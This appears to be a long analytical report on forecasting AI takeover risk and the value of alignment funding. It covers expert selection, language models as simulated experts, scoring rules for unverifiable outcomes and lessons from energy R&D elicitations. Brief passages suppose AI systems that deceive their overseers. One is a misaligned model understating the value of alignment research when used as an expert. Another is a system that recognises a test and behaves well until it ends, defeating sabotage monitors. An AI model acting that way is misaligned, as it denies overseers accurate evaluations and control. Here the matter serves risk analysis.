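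The groups differed more in their starting assumptions. Sceptics expected the world to change slowly, as it usually has. Concerned participants started from the observation that more intelligent species have often driven less intelligent ones extinct. They also gave more weight to theoretical arguments with several steps, which the sceptics distrusted. A reader of the institute's summary suggested that this difference might come from the positions themselves rather than from temperament, because someone who predicts a break with history has to explain why it will happen, and that takes more steps than pointing to the past. Another reader replied that long arguments about the future are usually wrong, even when a position requires them.

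Much of the disagreement in the table seems to be about timing. The groups are only 10 points apart when the question covers a thousand years and uses a wider definition of harm that includes large falls in population or well-being. A question that stops at 2045 does not reveal this, because a sceptic who expects serious trouble in 2300 gives nearly the same answer as someone who expects none.

Combining the two camps' forecasts would give a number that depends mostly on the method. The mean of the concerned camp's 20% and the sceptics' 0.12% is about 10%, while the geometric mean of odds gives about 1.7%. With two sceptics for every concerned participant, the mean would be 6.7%. A funder learns more from both figures than from an average, because her estimate of her programme's value depends on which group she believes, and an average doesn't help her decide.

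### Who counts as an expert

The people who know most about alignment work on it, and many of them chose the work because they were worried. Suppose that among 1,000 graduates in machine learning, 100 put the risk of an AI takeover at 40% and the other 900 put it at 5%. The average is 8.5%. If 20% of the worried graduates and 1% of the others go into alignment, the field gains 20 worried people and 9 unworried ones. Their average estimate is 29% before any of them has learned anything about alignment.

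Experience could also produce that 29%, if people became more worried as they learned more. A survey of current alignment researchers can't separate the two explanations. It would help to ask people on their first day and again two years later, if the organisers also followed those who left, because when an optimist such as Garriga-Alonso leaves, the remaining researchers are more pessimistic on average.

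Other groups have their own selection effects. Superforecasters earned the title mostly on questions that resolve within months or a few years, where forecasts of little change usually score well. Engineers at AI companies may have joined because they weren't very worried. Even a random sample can become skewed when few people reply. If a fifth of those invited are worried, and worried people are twice as likely to answer, they make up a third of the responses.

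Alignment researchers also have a financial interest in the coin-toss question, because some of them would receive the $500 million. They might still be right about what it would achieve, and leaving them out would remove most of the people who know how the work is done. Hanea and Nane mention consent forms on which experts disclose conflicts of interest. The funder could also ask alignment researchers only what the programme would produce, such as better monitors. It could then ask people with nothing to gain how much those products would lower the risk.

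She could also recruit equal numbers from several backgrounds, report each group separately and decide how to combine the answers before she sees them. This stops the result from depending on who happened to reply, as it partly did in Bensinger's survey, or on whom the organisers knew, which was a complaint about the Summit survey. It doesn't remove anybody's bias.

### Language models as experts

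Panels like these are slow and expensive, and few people understand both AI and the field it might affect. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop where 22 specialists discussed whether large language models could replace the experts. The person running the elicitation asks a model to answer as, for example, an experienced security analyst, then repeats the question with other invented experts. Murray and colleagues have explored this method in their work on cyberattacks.

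The early results that Jackson and colleagues review are mixed. A report from the research group SaferAI found that simulated experts gave coherent estimates of cybersecurity risks that moved in plausible directions. AutoElicit used language models to supply starting assumptions for statistical models, but its developers tested it on well-defined tasks such as clinical classification. Another study found that telling a model to act as an expert improved its answers, but that models disagreed with each other and favoured situations well represented in their training data. AI takeover appears often in such data, but in fiction and argument rather than in records of events.

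Agreement with real experts doesn't show that simulated experts' estimates are accurate. Some researchers have reported high correlations between the two, but a correlation can be high even if every simulated estimate is ten times too large. Even an exact match wouldn't be enough, because the humans may be wrong. The two groups in the 2023 collaboration were so far apart that a simulated risk estimate of 20% would agree with one group and an estimate of 0.12% would agree with the other. An estimate of 3% would agree with neither and might still be the most accurate. The published forecasts may also be in a model's training data, in which case agreement shows little more than that the model can reproduce them.

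A crowd of simulated experts is much smaller than it looks. If n experts' errors have a correlation of ρ with each other, their average is as reliable as that of

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent experts. Fifteen people whose errors have a correlation of 0.3 are worth about 2.9 independent ones. Fifty characters played by the same model might have a correlation of 0.8, and would then be worth about 1.2. (Both correlations are invented.) Using models from several companies would help somewhat, although they learn from much of the same text.

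Jackson and colleagues also raise a problem of circularity, since these estimates would come from the same kind of system whose risks people are trying to assess. As models become better at recognising evaluations, their answers could become systematically biased. This bias is a particular concern for the coin-toss question, because a misaligned model might have a reason to understate the value of alignment research. Jackson and colleagues don't rule the method out, given how scarce human experts are, but they want human oversight and much more validation. For now, a funder could safely use a model to find ambiguities in her questions before the panel sees them, since people can check each suggestion.

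## Scoring forecasts whose outcome cannot be observed

If the coin in the funder's question lands heads, she can never score even a well-run panel's forecasts for tails. She can score the forecasts for heads, but she will learn little from them about the forecasters' skill.

### How little one outcome reveals

Suppose an optimist gives a 5% chance of a takeover before 2045 and a pessimist gives 25%. If 2045 arrives without a takeover, the optimist had given that outcome 95% and the pessimist 75%, so the evidence favours the optimist by 0.95/0.75, or 1.27 to 1. A funder who had thought the two equally likely to be right should now give the optimist a 56% chance of being right. She would need 13 independent outcomes like this one to reach odds of 20 to 1 in the optimist's favour. A takeover would favour the pessimist by 5 to 1, but perhaps nobody would be able to use that evidence.

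A safe outcome barely distinguishes between forecasters even when they disagree more widely. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2023 collaboration, the sceptics' final estimate of the risk of catastrophe by 2100 was 0.12%, and the concerned group's was 20%. Reaching 2100 without a catastrophe would favour the sceptics by only 1.25 to 1, because the concerned group also gave that outcome an 80% chance. A safe outcome can count against a forecaster by more than 2 to 1 only if she put the risk above 50%, whatever her rival's forecast.

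### Nobody gets paid after a catastrophe

Scoring can also give forecasters a reason to lie. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (Lehmann, 2024) reviews more than 25 ways to reward honest answers that nobody can verify. In one example, a manager asks for the probability that the firm will go bankrupt next quarter and promises to pay for accuracy afterwards. The respondent will be paid only if the firm survives, so she should say zero whatever she believes.

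The same thing happens with a takeover. Suppose a forecaster believes the risk is 25%, and her penalty is her squared error, applied only if civilisation survives. Her expected penalty is 0.75 × 0.25², or 0.047, if she reports 25%, and zero if she reports zero.

Lehmann points out that experts who forecast whether ten studies will replicate have a reason to be honest as long as somebody might repeat at least one of them. This works even for a question that organisers will probably never check, when the chance of a check doesn't depend on the answer. A question about AI takeover is different because organisers can check it only if the answer is no.

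A bet could pay the pessimist today and have her repay $100 in 19 years if no takeover has happened. But the sum she would accept depends on how she values future money as well as on her forecast. Someone who puts the risk at 25% and discounts future money at 4% a year would accept about $36, and so would someone who puts the risk at 5% and discounts at 5.3%. Organisers could instead pay everyone a fixed fee, which would remove the reason to lie but also any financial reason to think hard.

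### Predicting other forecasters

Reciprocal scoring rewards forecasters for predicting each other's forecasts. *Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) describes a version in which organisers recruit people with strong forecasting records and divide them into two teams that can't communicate. Each person's prize shrinks as the squared distance between their forecast and the other team's median grows. If that median is a 70% chance of success, someone who said 65% has a squared distance of 0.0025, and someone who said 50% has one of 0.04. Because the prizes depend only on the forecasts, organisers can award them without waiting to see whether alignment succeeds.

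Forecasters who all want to match each other could settle on any answer. Karger and colleagues imagine Anna, Bob and Charlie estimating how many people pandemics will kill in the next century, with a prize if all three agree. They could all say zero without doing any work, 100 million after a quick search, or 500 million after careful modelling. In each case, no one gains by changing their answer alone. But if Bob and Charlie know that Anna always does careful work, and everyone believes that careful work leads to the same answer, Bob and Charlie can win only by doing the work too.

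In June 2021, Karger and colleagues tested the method on questions whose outcomes could be observed. They asked 1,284 people, recruited online, to predict ten quantities for 30 June, such as the oil price, the temperature in Sydney and COVID-19 cases in India. A randomly chosen third competed for prizes based on the true values. Another third competed to match a panel of superforecasters, and the rest entered a lottery in which accuracy did not matter. In the table below, zero is the lottery group's average error, and lower numbers mean greater accuracy. The lottery group's median is below zero because a few very bad forecasters raised its average error.

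| Group | People | Median error, best guesses | Median error, all five percentiles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lottery | 433 | −0.34 | −0.32 |
| Scored against true values | 423 | −0.53 | −0.61 |
| Scored against superforecasters | 428 | −0.52 | −0.51 |
| Superforecasters | 17 | −0.87 | −0.82 |

For best guesses, reciprocal scoring worked as well as ordinary scoring, and both did better than the lottery. Reciprocal scoring did slightly worse on the measure in the last column, which averages the squared errors of each person's 5th, 25th, 50th, 75th and 95th percentiles. People who give narrow ranges score better on that measure, even if they are overconfident, so the gap is weak evidence against reciprocal scoring.

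Lehmann notes that the participants were predicting superforecasters' answers, not those of a group like themselves. The organisers also told them in the instructions that the best way to win was to be accurate. The experiment therefore shows that people try harder when organisers compare them with a panel they believe to be accurate, but no panel has a comparable record on AI takeover.

Karger and colleagues also used the method to compare interventions. In the summer of 2020, two teams of about a dozen skilled forecasters estimated how many Americans would die of COVID-19 that year, and how many would die if the government immediately introduced each of 13 policies or bundles of policies. The teams ranked the policies similarly, with a rank correlation of 0.83. Despite this agreement, their median forecast without new policies was about 280,000 deaths, below the actual toll of just under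 379,000. They also ranked a three-week stay-at-home order as the best single policy. Several later studies found only weak evidence for such orders, though the orders they examined were often less strict.

### Guessing the consensus

The main objection to reciprocal scoring is that it rewards people for guessing what others think. Lehmann illustrates this with a game in which players win by giving a picture the same label. A player who recognises an Iberian lynx should write "lynx", because her partner probably won't know the species. After the COVID-19 tournament, seven of the 19 forecasters who completed an anonymous survey said they had sometimes reported forecasts that differed from their true beliefs, by about 15% on average. All seven had used their own team's median to guess the other team's, even where they thought it might be wrong.

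Suppose an employee of an AI company learns that an unpublished safety test went badly, and her estimate of success falls from 70% to 50%. If she expects the other team to forecast 70%, she expects a squared distance of 0.04 from their forecast if she reports 50% and zero if she reports 70%, so she expects a better score for hiding her new estimate. Karger and colleagues would address this by using large teams that share information freely. If each of 50 people on the other team independently has a 10% chance of finding the same fact, the chance that they all miss it is 0.5%. With only seven people, it is 48%. A larger team may not help when the fact is a company secret, since outsiders may have no chance of finding it.

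It is doubtful that careful work leads forecasters to the same answer about AI risk. After eight weeks, the concerned and sceptical groups in the 2023 collaboration still differed by a factor of more than 100. If organisers scored a concerned forecaster against the sceptics' median, she would score best by reporting about 0.12%, and support for the sceptics' view would appear to grow even though she had not changed her mind.

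Srinivasan, Karger and Chen (2023), in *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes*, propose a market that might reward people for revealing private information. Participants make predictions one after another, and after each prediction the market closes with some probability. The organisers then pay all but the last few participants according to how close their predictions were to the final one. Later participants see the earlier predictions, so someone with unusual information can hope that the final prediction will reflect it. Srinivasan and colleagues prove that honesty is an equilibrium, meaning that nobody gains by lying if they expect everyone else to be honest. But people who expect later participants to ignore an unpopular view still have a reason to keep it to themselves.

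### The Bayesian truth serum

Drazen Prelec's Bayesian truth serum (2004) tries to reward honest minority opinions. Respondents choose one of several answers and predict what share of the group will choose each. Someone who chooses answer k scores

ln(x̄ₖ/ȳₖ) + α Σⱼ x̄ⱼ ln(yⱼ/x̄ⱼ)

Here x̄ⱼ is the share of respondents who chose answer j, yⱼ is her prediction of that share, and ȳⱼ is the geometric mean of everyone's predictions of it. The sum covers all possible answers, and α is a positive weight. The part before the plus sign, the information score, is high if her answer is more common than people predicted. The rest, the prediction score, is zero if she predicted every share exactly and negative otherwise.

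Suppose a funder asks ten people whether her programme would raise the chance of alignment success by at least five percentage points. Four say yes and predict that 40% of the group will agree with them. Six say no and predict that only 20% will say yes. With α set to 1, the scores are:

| Answer | Actual share | Geometric mean of predictions | Information score | Prediction score | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
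| Yes | 40% | 26.4% | 0.42 | 0 | 0.42 |
| No | 60% | 71.3% | −0.17 | −0.10 | −0.28 |

"Yes" scores better, although it is the minority answer, because it is more common than the group predicted. In theory, respondents can't exploit this by guessing which answer will do well. Each treats her own opinion as a small piece of evidence about how common that opinion is, so she expects people with other opinions to underestimate how common it is. If everyone else is honest, her honest answer is therefore the one she expects to be more common than the group predicts.

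Prelec's original proof assumes a group so large that no single answer noticeably changes the share of respondents choosing each option. In a group of ten, each answer moves a share by ten percentage points. Later versions of the method work for smaller groups. The proof also assumes that respondents start with the same beliefs about the spread of opinion and differ only because of what each has privately learned, but the two camps in the 2023 collaboration seemed to start from different assumptions.

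A respondent's own view must also be informative about what others think. Alignment researchers often know each other's views from conferences and blog posts. If everyone can predict the shares exactly, x̄ₖ equals ȳₖ for every answer, the logarithm is zero, and answering honestly adds nothing to the score. If only one respondent knows the others' answers and predictions, she can use them to raise her score by answering dishonestly. In the example, if she believes the answer is no, she could raise her score from −0.28 to 0.42 by saying yes. A few friends could do the same by coordinating their answers.

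Even if the method works perfectly, it only elicits honest opinions, and an honest expert can still be wrong about a takeover. Karger and colleagues mention studies which found that the truth serum makes people more honest in online surveys. Lehmann, however, calls the evidence for such mechanisms in general "sparse and weak" and doesn't yet recommend using them in science, policy or business. Most of these mechanisms are so complicated that respondents can't see how their answers affect their rewards, so the rewards are unlikely to change what they say.

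### Whether the numbers fit together

Organisers can check whether a forecaster's own answers are consistent without comparing them with anyone else's. If R stands for the possible allocations, her estimates should satisfy

P(S) = Σ P(R) × P(S | R)

Suppose an expert gives alignment an 80% chance of success under high effort and 50% otherwise. She thinks high effort has a 30% chance, and puts the overall chance of success at 70%. Her other answers imply 0.3 × 80% + 0.7 × 50%, or 59%, so at least one of the four numbers has to change. She could lower the overall figure to 59%, raise the chance of high effort to 67%, or raise the chance of success without high effort to 66%. Changing only the 80% wouldn't work, because it would have to become 117%.

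If she is willing to bet at these odds, someone can take her money whatever happens. He charges her 70 cents for a contract that pays $1 if alignment succeeds. He then pays her 24 cents for a contract that pays $1 if alignment succeeds after high effort, and 35 cents for one that pays $1 if it succeeds without high effort. The payouts cancel, and he keeps 11 cents.

The check applies only to conditional estimates, since interventional ones needn't average to the overall forecast.

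Passing the check doesn't make a forecast accurate, but consistent forecasters might be more accurate on average. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2024) tested this on forecasters built from eight language models. The questions were about events that the models couldn't have seen in training but whose outcomes were already known. The paper compared the forecasters' Brier scores with the profit that someone could guarantee by betting against their inconsistencies. A positive correlation in the table means that less consistent forecasters also made less accurate forecasts.

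| Check | Correlation, questions from forecasting sites | Correlation, questions from news articles |
|---|---|---|
| P(A) × P(B given A) = P(A and B) | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| The same rule with three events | 0.78 | 0.75 |
| P(A) + P(not A) = 1 | 0.60 | −0.36 |
| Overall probability = weighted sum of conditional ones | 0.20 | −0.11 |
| All ten checks combined | 0.62 | 0.49 |

Consistency predicted accuracy overall, but the weighted-sum check, which matters most for comparing allocations, was among the weakest predictors. With a different measure of inconsistency, its correlations were 0.77 and 0.06. Paleka and colleagues also warn that they tested few forecasters, and that part of the correlation may arise because better models are both more consistent and more accurate. The strong results in the top rows are more encouraging for estimates like Carlsmith's, because breaking a forecast into steps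 means multiplying conditional probabilities. The evidence comes from language models answering questions about a few months of news, not from people estimating the chance of an AI takeover.

Adjusting a forecaster's numbers to make them consistent is different from finding a forecaster who is already consistent. Paleka and colleagues adjusted one model's forecasts to remove inconsistencies. The adjusted forecasts did better on the checks used in the adjustment, but not reliably on other checks or on accuracy. Even a forecaster who answers 50% to every question passes the weighted-sum check perfectly.

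Results from newer systems are more mixed. *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (Yuan, Alur and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-5.1 with a search tool and still found many contradictions between its answers to related questions. One way of removing them all made the Brier score about 4% worse, while a simple mathematical adjustment improved it by about 3%. The best results came from a smaller model trained to read the reasoning behind each forecast before revising it. This reduced the inconsistencies by 82–90% and improved the Brier score by 9.3%. Without the written reasoning, the score improved by only 2.7%.

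*LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) described logical consistency as already reliable in most models. The findings may be compatible, because a model can identify how two questions are related and still give contradictory answers when it answers them separately, as GPT-5.1 did. Accuracy may also lead to consistency rather than the reverse. *Revealed Rationality* (2026) cites research in which training models on real outcomes made their forecasts more consistent, although consistency was not a goal of the training.

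For a human panel, the results of Yuan and colleagues suggest returning contradictory answers to the expert with her written reasons, instead of correcting the numbers for her. In the example, she might realise that she was picturing a world that tries hard when she answered 70%, though she had given that world only a 30% chance. The check can't settle the larger disagreements, because someone who puts the risk of takeover at 0.12% and someone who puts it at 20% can both be consistent.

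### Near-term proxy questions

Organisers can also score experts on questions that will be settled soon and are related to the outcome they care about, such as whether monitors will catch at least 80% of sabotage attempts in a standard test by the end of 2028. If Q is the event that monitors reach this threshold, an expert's overall estimate is again a weighted sum, P(S) = P(Q)P(S | Q) + P(not Q)P(S | not Q).

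The answer in 2028 will help score P(Q) but not the other two estimates, which describe how the proxy is connected to alignment success. Two people can disagree about that connection while making identical near-term forecasts. The figures below are invented.

| Estimate | Forecaster A | Forecaster B |
|---|---|---|
| Monitors reach 80% | 70% | 70% |
| Alignment succeeds if they do | 90% | 55% |
| Alignment succeeds if they don't | 40% | 50% |
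| Alignment succeeds overall | 75% | 53.5% |

A and B will get the same Brier score in 2028, although their overall forecasts differ by more than 21 points. If the monitors reach 80%, A should become much more optimistic and B only slightly. Their records would not show which reaction was right.

A good record on proxies is a reason to trust someone's forecast about takeover only if the two tasks need similar abilities. Knowing recent trends and reading the resolution rules closely helps a great deal with a question about 2028, while judging takeover risk depends more on weighing arguments about systems that nobody has built. Organisers can test part of this by checking whether people who do well on one-year questions also do well on five-year questions. They would still have to assume that the pattern holds for events of a kind that has never happened.

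The proxy also has to keep tracking the outcome as AI systems and people's behaviour change. Monitors that catch today's systems may fail against one that recognises the test and behaves well until it is over. If funders reward high catch rates, developers may tune their monitors to the test. An expert could then predict the catch rate perfectly and still be badly wrong about safety.

A long list of proxies may provide less evidence than it seems to. Twenty questions about AI in 2028 might all depend on how fast AI progresses, so one lucky guess about its pace could make a forecaster look skilled on most of them. If the errors have a correlation of 0.3, 20 questions are worth about three independent ones, by the formula used earlier for groups of experts. Questions about different subjects would separate luck from skill better, but they would be less relevant to alignment.

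In *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) acknowledge that good proxies for long-run outcomes are hard to find. They suggest having top forecasters predict each other's judgements about which questions are most informative. In the example, this would give A and B a reason to think carefully about how much the monitors matter, but they could also score well by repeating the usual view.

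They also argue that better forecasts would save a very large number of lives in expectation, even if forecasts improved only for events one to five years away. A funder could use such forecasts to choose between grants, because most research projects produce results within that time.

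## How forecasts conditional on budgets have fared in energy research

For decades, energy agencies have asked experts what a technology would achieve with more or less research money. These questions have the same form as the funder's question about alignment, but they concern things like the price of a battery, which somebody can look up ten years later. But an agency spends only one of the budgets, so the outcome can test only the part of the forecast made for that budget.

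### A panel on hybrid cars

The National Research Council's *Prospective Evaluation of Applied Energy Research and Development at DOE (Phase Two)* (2007) describes one such exercise step by step. The council, which advised the US government on science, set up six panels to evaluate research programmes at the Department of Energy (DOE). The panel on hybrid cars had nine members from industry and universities and met twice in the autumn of 2005, for two days each time.

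The panel compared DOE spending at its current rate with DOE spending nothing. The three research areas the panel examined (batteries, lightweight materials, and engines and fuels) had received about $220 million over four years. Guidance from the National Academies, the council's parent body, also includes technical and managerial support among the resources that such a forecast assumes.

For each area, the panel defined several levels of success. For batteries, high success meant one that lasted 15 years, delivered 25 kilowatts for ten seconds and cost $20 per kilowatt, compared with about $35 at the time. Moderate success meant the same performance at $28, and low success meant a 10% improvement by 2010.

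Each member estimated the probability of every level with and without DOE's programme, and the panel averaged the answers. In discussion, members first considered how much the programme would raise the chance of the better results, and then how likely those results were. They did this for three possible futures: the government's reference forecast, one with high oil and gas prices, and one with limits on carbon emissions.

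The table below adds up the panel's probabilities for engines and car bodies under the reference forecast. The deadlines were 2010 for engines and 2012 for car-body weight.

| Result | With DOE's programme | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Engines reach 45% efficiency, not just 42% | 18% | 13% |
| Cars become 25% lighter, not just 10% | 40% | 37% |
| Emission controls cost 1% of fuel economy, not 3% | 42% | 35% |
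| All three of these | 3% | 2% |
| None of these | 29% | 36% |

The panel didn't believe anyone could meet DOE's goal of halving the weight of cars by 2012. The programme raises most of the panel's probabilities by only a few percentage points, partly because the panel expected carmakers and their suppliers to continue similar work without DOE. The probability-weighted average improvement in the fuel economy of conventional cars is about 24% with the programme and 23% without it.

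A small gain could still be worth a lot of money, because Americans were buying 16 to 17 million new cars and light trucks a year. Under one set of assumptions about hybrid sales, the panel valued the whole programme at $5.9 billion. That figure compares the existing budget with no funding. The National Research Council points out that its method doesn't calculate marginal benefits, so it can't directly show what another $10 million would add, or the slope of the response curve at the existing budget.

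The deadlines have passed, but knowing whether engines reached 45% efficiency would reveal little about the programme's effect, because failure was likely both with the programme (82%) and without it (87%). Researchers would need to observe roughly 800 funded programmes and 800 similar unfunded ones to have an 80% chance of detecting a 5-point gain like this one at the usual significance level.

### Carbon storage with the wrong budget and no tax

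Another of the council's panels studied the capture and underground storage of carbon dioxide from coal plants. DOE expected to spend $875 million on this technology by 2020. The main question was how much capture and storage would add to the cost of electricity. The panel assumed a tax of $100 per ton of carbon from 2012, because it thought nobody would use the technology without some limit on emissions. DOE had made its own assumptions about the effect of its research.

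| Added cost of electricity in 2017 | With DOE's research | Without it | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Panel's average | 24% | 28% | 4 points |
| DOE's assumption | 10% | 57% | 47 points |

DOE was more optimistic than the panel about what would happen with its funding and much more pessimistic about what would happen without it. The panel thought a carbon tax would make companies do much of the research themselves. An earlier panel had valued the same programme at $35 billion, compared with the new panel's estimate of $3.5 billion. The National Research Council says the estimates differ mainly because the earlier panel did not adequately consider what would happen without DOE or how competing technologies would develop.

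Panel members also disagreed by more than the programme's estimated effect. Their estimates of the added cost in 2012 without DOE's support ranged from 32% to 39%, while the programme was estimated to lower the average by about 2 points. People who disagree about the cost can still agree about how much the research would reduce it, so this disagreement matters less than it seems to.

The conditions in these forecasts never held. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Carbon Capture and Sequestration*, Congress appropriated nearly $7 billion for research, development and demonstration in this field between fiscal years 2008 and 2015. That is nearly eight times the $875 million in the panel's scenario, although it covers a wider range of work. Congress did not introduce a carbon tax in 2012. As of 2015, no commercial project in the United States captured and buried carbon dioxide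 on an industrial scale solely to store it.

The panel had predicted that nobody would use the technology without limits on emissions, so this result doesn't necessarily mean the research failed. Its cost estimates assumed a tax that was never introduced and a much smaller budget than the real one, so the actual costs can't show whether the estimates were right.

### Several budgets and many experts

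Other studies compare more than two budgets. *Expert Elicitation of Cost, Performance, and RD&D Budgets for Coal Power* asked 13 experts from government, universities and companies to estimate the cost and performance of coal plants in 2030 under four funding scenarios. The experts also recommended a budget of their own and divided it between types of research, from basic science to demonstration plants. Fixing the scenarios in advance means that experts who give different cost estimates are still assuming the same funding.

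Pooling such studies gives a rough idea of how much experts expect research spending to achieve. *Expert views and disagreements about potential energy technology R&D* combines work by three research groups on nuclear power, solar power, carbon capture, bioelectricity and biofuels. For most of these technologies, the median expected reduction in cost by 2030 was around 20% at the budgets considered, which is useful but modest. This figure doesn't measure the effect of doubling a budget. A technology that needs $1 billion of research to get 20% cheaper is also a worse investment than one that needs $100 million, if the savings are otherwise equal.

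Experts also disagree about technologies that people already understand fairly well. *Carbon capture and storage* (Baker, Chon and Keisler, 2009) found significant disagreement even over the most mature technology in the study. *Too Early to Pick Winners* (Anadon, Baker and colleagues, 2016) argues that such disagreement is a reason to spread research money over several technologies.

Suppose one expert thinks the whole budget would give technology A a 60% chance of success, or technology B a 10% chance, and a second expert thinks the reverse. If both experts are equally likely to be right, spending everything on either technology gives a 35% chance. If halving a technology's funding lowers a 60% chance to 40% and a 10% chance to 7%, funding both gives a 44% chance that at least one succeeds, whichever expert is right. But if halving the funding also halved each chance, splitting the budget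 would give about 34%, slightly worse than funding one technology. The argument for splitting the budget therefore depends on diminishing returns as well as disagreement between experts.

Studies that pool surveys can also confuse the effect of money with the effects of who answered and how. If one group interviews academics about a large budget and another sends an online form to industry engineers about a small one, the difference in answers could come from the budget, the experts' employers or the format. Anadon, Nemet and Verdolini (2013) combined three surveys to examine this problem in *The Future Costs of Nuclear Power Using Multiple Expert Elicitations*, and wrote that little was known about how survey design affects such estimates.

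### Forecasts checked against 2019 costs

In *Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts* (2021), Meng, Way and colleagues tested experts' cost forecasts against those of simple statistical models, using six energy technologies for which they had both past expert forecasts and actual costs. They generated the models' forecasts as if in various past years, then compared both kinds of forecast with costs in 2019.

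The models used one of two rules. Under Wright's law, the cost falls by a fixed percentage each time cumulative production doubles:

cost = C₀ × (X/X₀)^(−b)

Here C₀ is the cost when total production was X₀, and X is total production now. If b is 0.32, each doubling of total production cuts the cost by about 20%. Under Moore's law, the cost falls by a fixed percentage each year, however much people build.

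The models' ranges captured the 2019 costs more often than the experts' ranges did, and the models' medians were closer. In Meng and colleagues' forecasts for 2030, the experts' ranges were also generally narrower than the models'. *A strategy to improve expert technology forecasts* (Savage, Davis and colleagues, 2021) cites earlier reviews that also found that actual values fell outside experts' ranges too often.

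Both methods underestimated progress for almost all the technologies. Meng and colleagues think the likely cause is that government policies, along with social and market forces, changed the whole energy sector. Wright's law suggests how this could happen. If a forecaster expects production to double twice and each doubling cuts the cost by 20%, she will predict a fall from $100 to $64. If subsidies instead cause production to double four times, the cost falls to $41, even though she was right about the effect of each doubling.

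These results don't show that experts are generally too pessimistic about research. The comparison included only technologies with an observed cost in 2019, which excludes any that nobody managed to build. The six technologies also shared many policies, so they amount to fewer than six independent tests. And DOE's assumptions about carbon capture were much more optimistic than the panel's.

The models also leave out research budgets and forecast costs only from production or from time. A model could therefore predict the 2019 cost of a technology very accurately without showing a funder what would have happened if a government had spent twice as much on research.

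Experts revise their forecasts as costs change. *Expert elicitation survey predicts 37% to 49% declines in wind energy costs* compares two surveys. The second suggested that wind power might play a larger role than previously anticipated, which the paper attributes to cost reductions over the preceding five years and to the further advances experts expected. A funder can therefore make some use of a poor forecast if she asks experts again before committing the rest of her money.

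### A date for every fusion budget

The U.S. Energy Research and Development Administration's *Fusion Power by Magnetic Confinement Program Plan* (1976) set out five levels of effort, called "Logics", for developing nuclear fusion, and gave a date when a demonstration power plant might start operating under each one. Costs cover the period from fiscal year 1978 until that date, in 1978 dollars.

| Logic | Funding | Total cost | Demonstration plant |
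|---|---|---|---|
| I | An arbitrary level of basic research | Not given | Possibly never |
| II | Grows moderately, and new projects wait for money | $16.2 billion | 2005 |
| III | Ample but reasonably limited | $15.5 billion | 1998 |
| IV | Money is only a secondary constraint | $14.8 billion | Early to mid-1990s |
| V | All reasonable requests are met at once | $20.1 billion | Around 1990 |

Logic II costs more than Logic IV, although its plant arrives about a decade later, because a slower programme pays for staff and laboratories for longer. Total spending therefore describes the effort poorly. An alignment forecast that specifies "$15 billion" without a timetable would have the same problem.

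The planners gave no probabilities. They said a faster programme could be riskier, because it moves on before all the results are in, or safer, because it tries more things at once, and that they couldn't quantify the net effect. They did vary their assumptions about the physics. With Logic III's funding, the first plant might open in 1995 if early results were good and in 2005 if they were poor. That ten-year difference is nearly as large as the one between the dates for Logics II and IV.

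*Historical Perspective on the United States Fusion Program* (Dean, 2004) recounts that Congress put the plan into law in 1980, calling for $20 billion over 20 years, but the energy crisis was ending and the government never carried the law out. Stephen Dean had chaired the task force behind the plan, so he isn't a neutral witness. In 1990, the fusion budget was $318 million. Logic II had called for $613 million that year and Logic III for $746 million, both in 1978 dollars, and prices had roughly doubled between 1978 and 1990.

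No demonstration plant had been built by 1998 or 2005, but this doesn't show whether the plan's dates were right, because they depended on funding that never arrived. Suppose a believer in the plan had given a plant by 1998 a 70% chance with Logic III's funding and a 2% chance with the actual funding, while a sceptic had said 5% and 1%. Both expected no plant with the actual funding, so its absence does little to show which of them was right. The actual budgets were closest to Logic I, for which the plan's only forecast was that a practical system might never exist, and almost any outcome would be consistent with that.

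The lessons people can draw from the cuts also depend on why they were made. Insofar as fusion lost funding because the energy crisis ended, the cuts had little to do with how hard the physics was, so they resemble a budget change imposed from outside. But Dean also describes scientists in the early 1990s who doubted that the tokamak, the leading type of reactor, could become simple and cheap enough. Their criticism slowed the programme further, so the low budgets of that decade partly reflect the difficulty of the problem.

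Even a well-funded project can miss its forecast date. In 2004, Dean reported that the multi-billion-dollar National Ignition Facility, a laser then under construction, was meant to ignite a fuel pellet around 2010. It didn't get more energy out of a pellet than the laser put in until December 2022. The facility uses a different approach to fusion from Logic III, so its delay doesn't show how late a fully funded Logic III would have been.

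The episode shows that a conditional forecast needs a separate forecast of its condition. The 1980 law passed by an overwhelming majority, so the funding might have seemed nearly certain. Greenblatt's 7% risk of takeover under Plan A likewise assumes strong international cooperation, and governments could sign an agreement without putting it into practice.

### What alignment forecasters can borrow

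An alignment panel could copy much of the procedure used for hybrid cars, especially the comparison with what would happen without the programme. AI companies do some safety research for their own reasons, as carmakers did with lighter materials. A funder who asks only what her programme would produce may repeat DOE's mistake and credit the programme with work that others would have done.

She could also define success as the car panel did for batteries, by combining performance with cost. High success might be a monitor that catches 95% of planted sabotage while adding no more than 5% to the cost of running an AI system. Moderate success might be a monitor that catches as much but adds 25%, which a company under competitive pressure might refuse to pay. Experts would give the probability of reaching each level by 2030 under annual budgets of $0, $50 million and $500 million. For costs and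 other quantities, they should give ranges, which, judging by the energy record, should probably be wider than feels natural.

A separate group could then judge how much such a monitor would lower the risk of a takeover. Baker, Chon and Keisler (2009) divided the work similarly in *Advanced solar R&D*, using experts' estimates of solar technology as inputs to a model of energy and climate. Their model could draw on data about energy use and prices, but nobody has comparable data on takeovers.

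Partial success is also worth less in some alignment problems than in energy research. A car that is 25% lighter still saves fuel, even if the goal was 50%, and the National Research Council notes that programmes can produce significant benefits without meeting their targets. A monitor that catches most sabotage could also prevent many small incidents. But if a single missed attempt is enough for a takeover, raising the catch rate from 50% to 75% may help very little against a system that can try repeatedly. Over ten independent attempts, that improvement raises the chance of catching every one from 0.1% to about 6%.

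The battery target also stayed at $20 per kilowatt while researchers worked towards it. AI systems change while researchers work on monitoring them and, unlike batteries, can perform better because they recognise a test. A forecast of a monitor's catch rate in 2030 therefore has to specify which models the monitor will check.

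## What track records show

Energy experts often gave ranges that were too narrow, even for technologies with decades of price data. People who estimate the chance of an AI takeover have no such data. The available evidence comes from related tasks: forecasting AI progress a few years ahead, forecasting politics over decades, and predicting the results of experiments.

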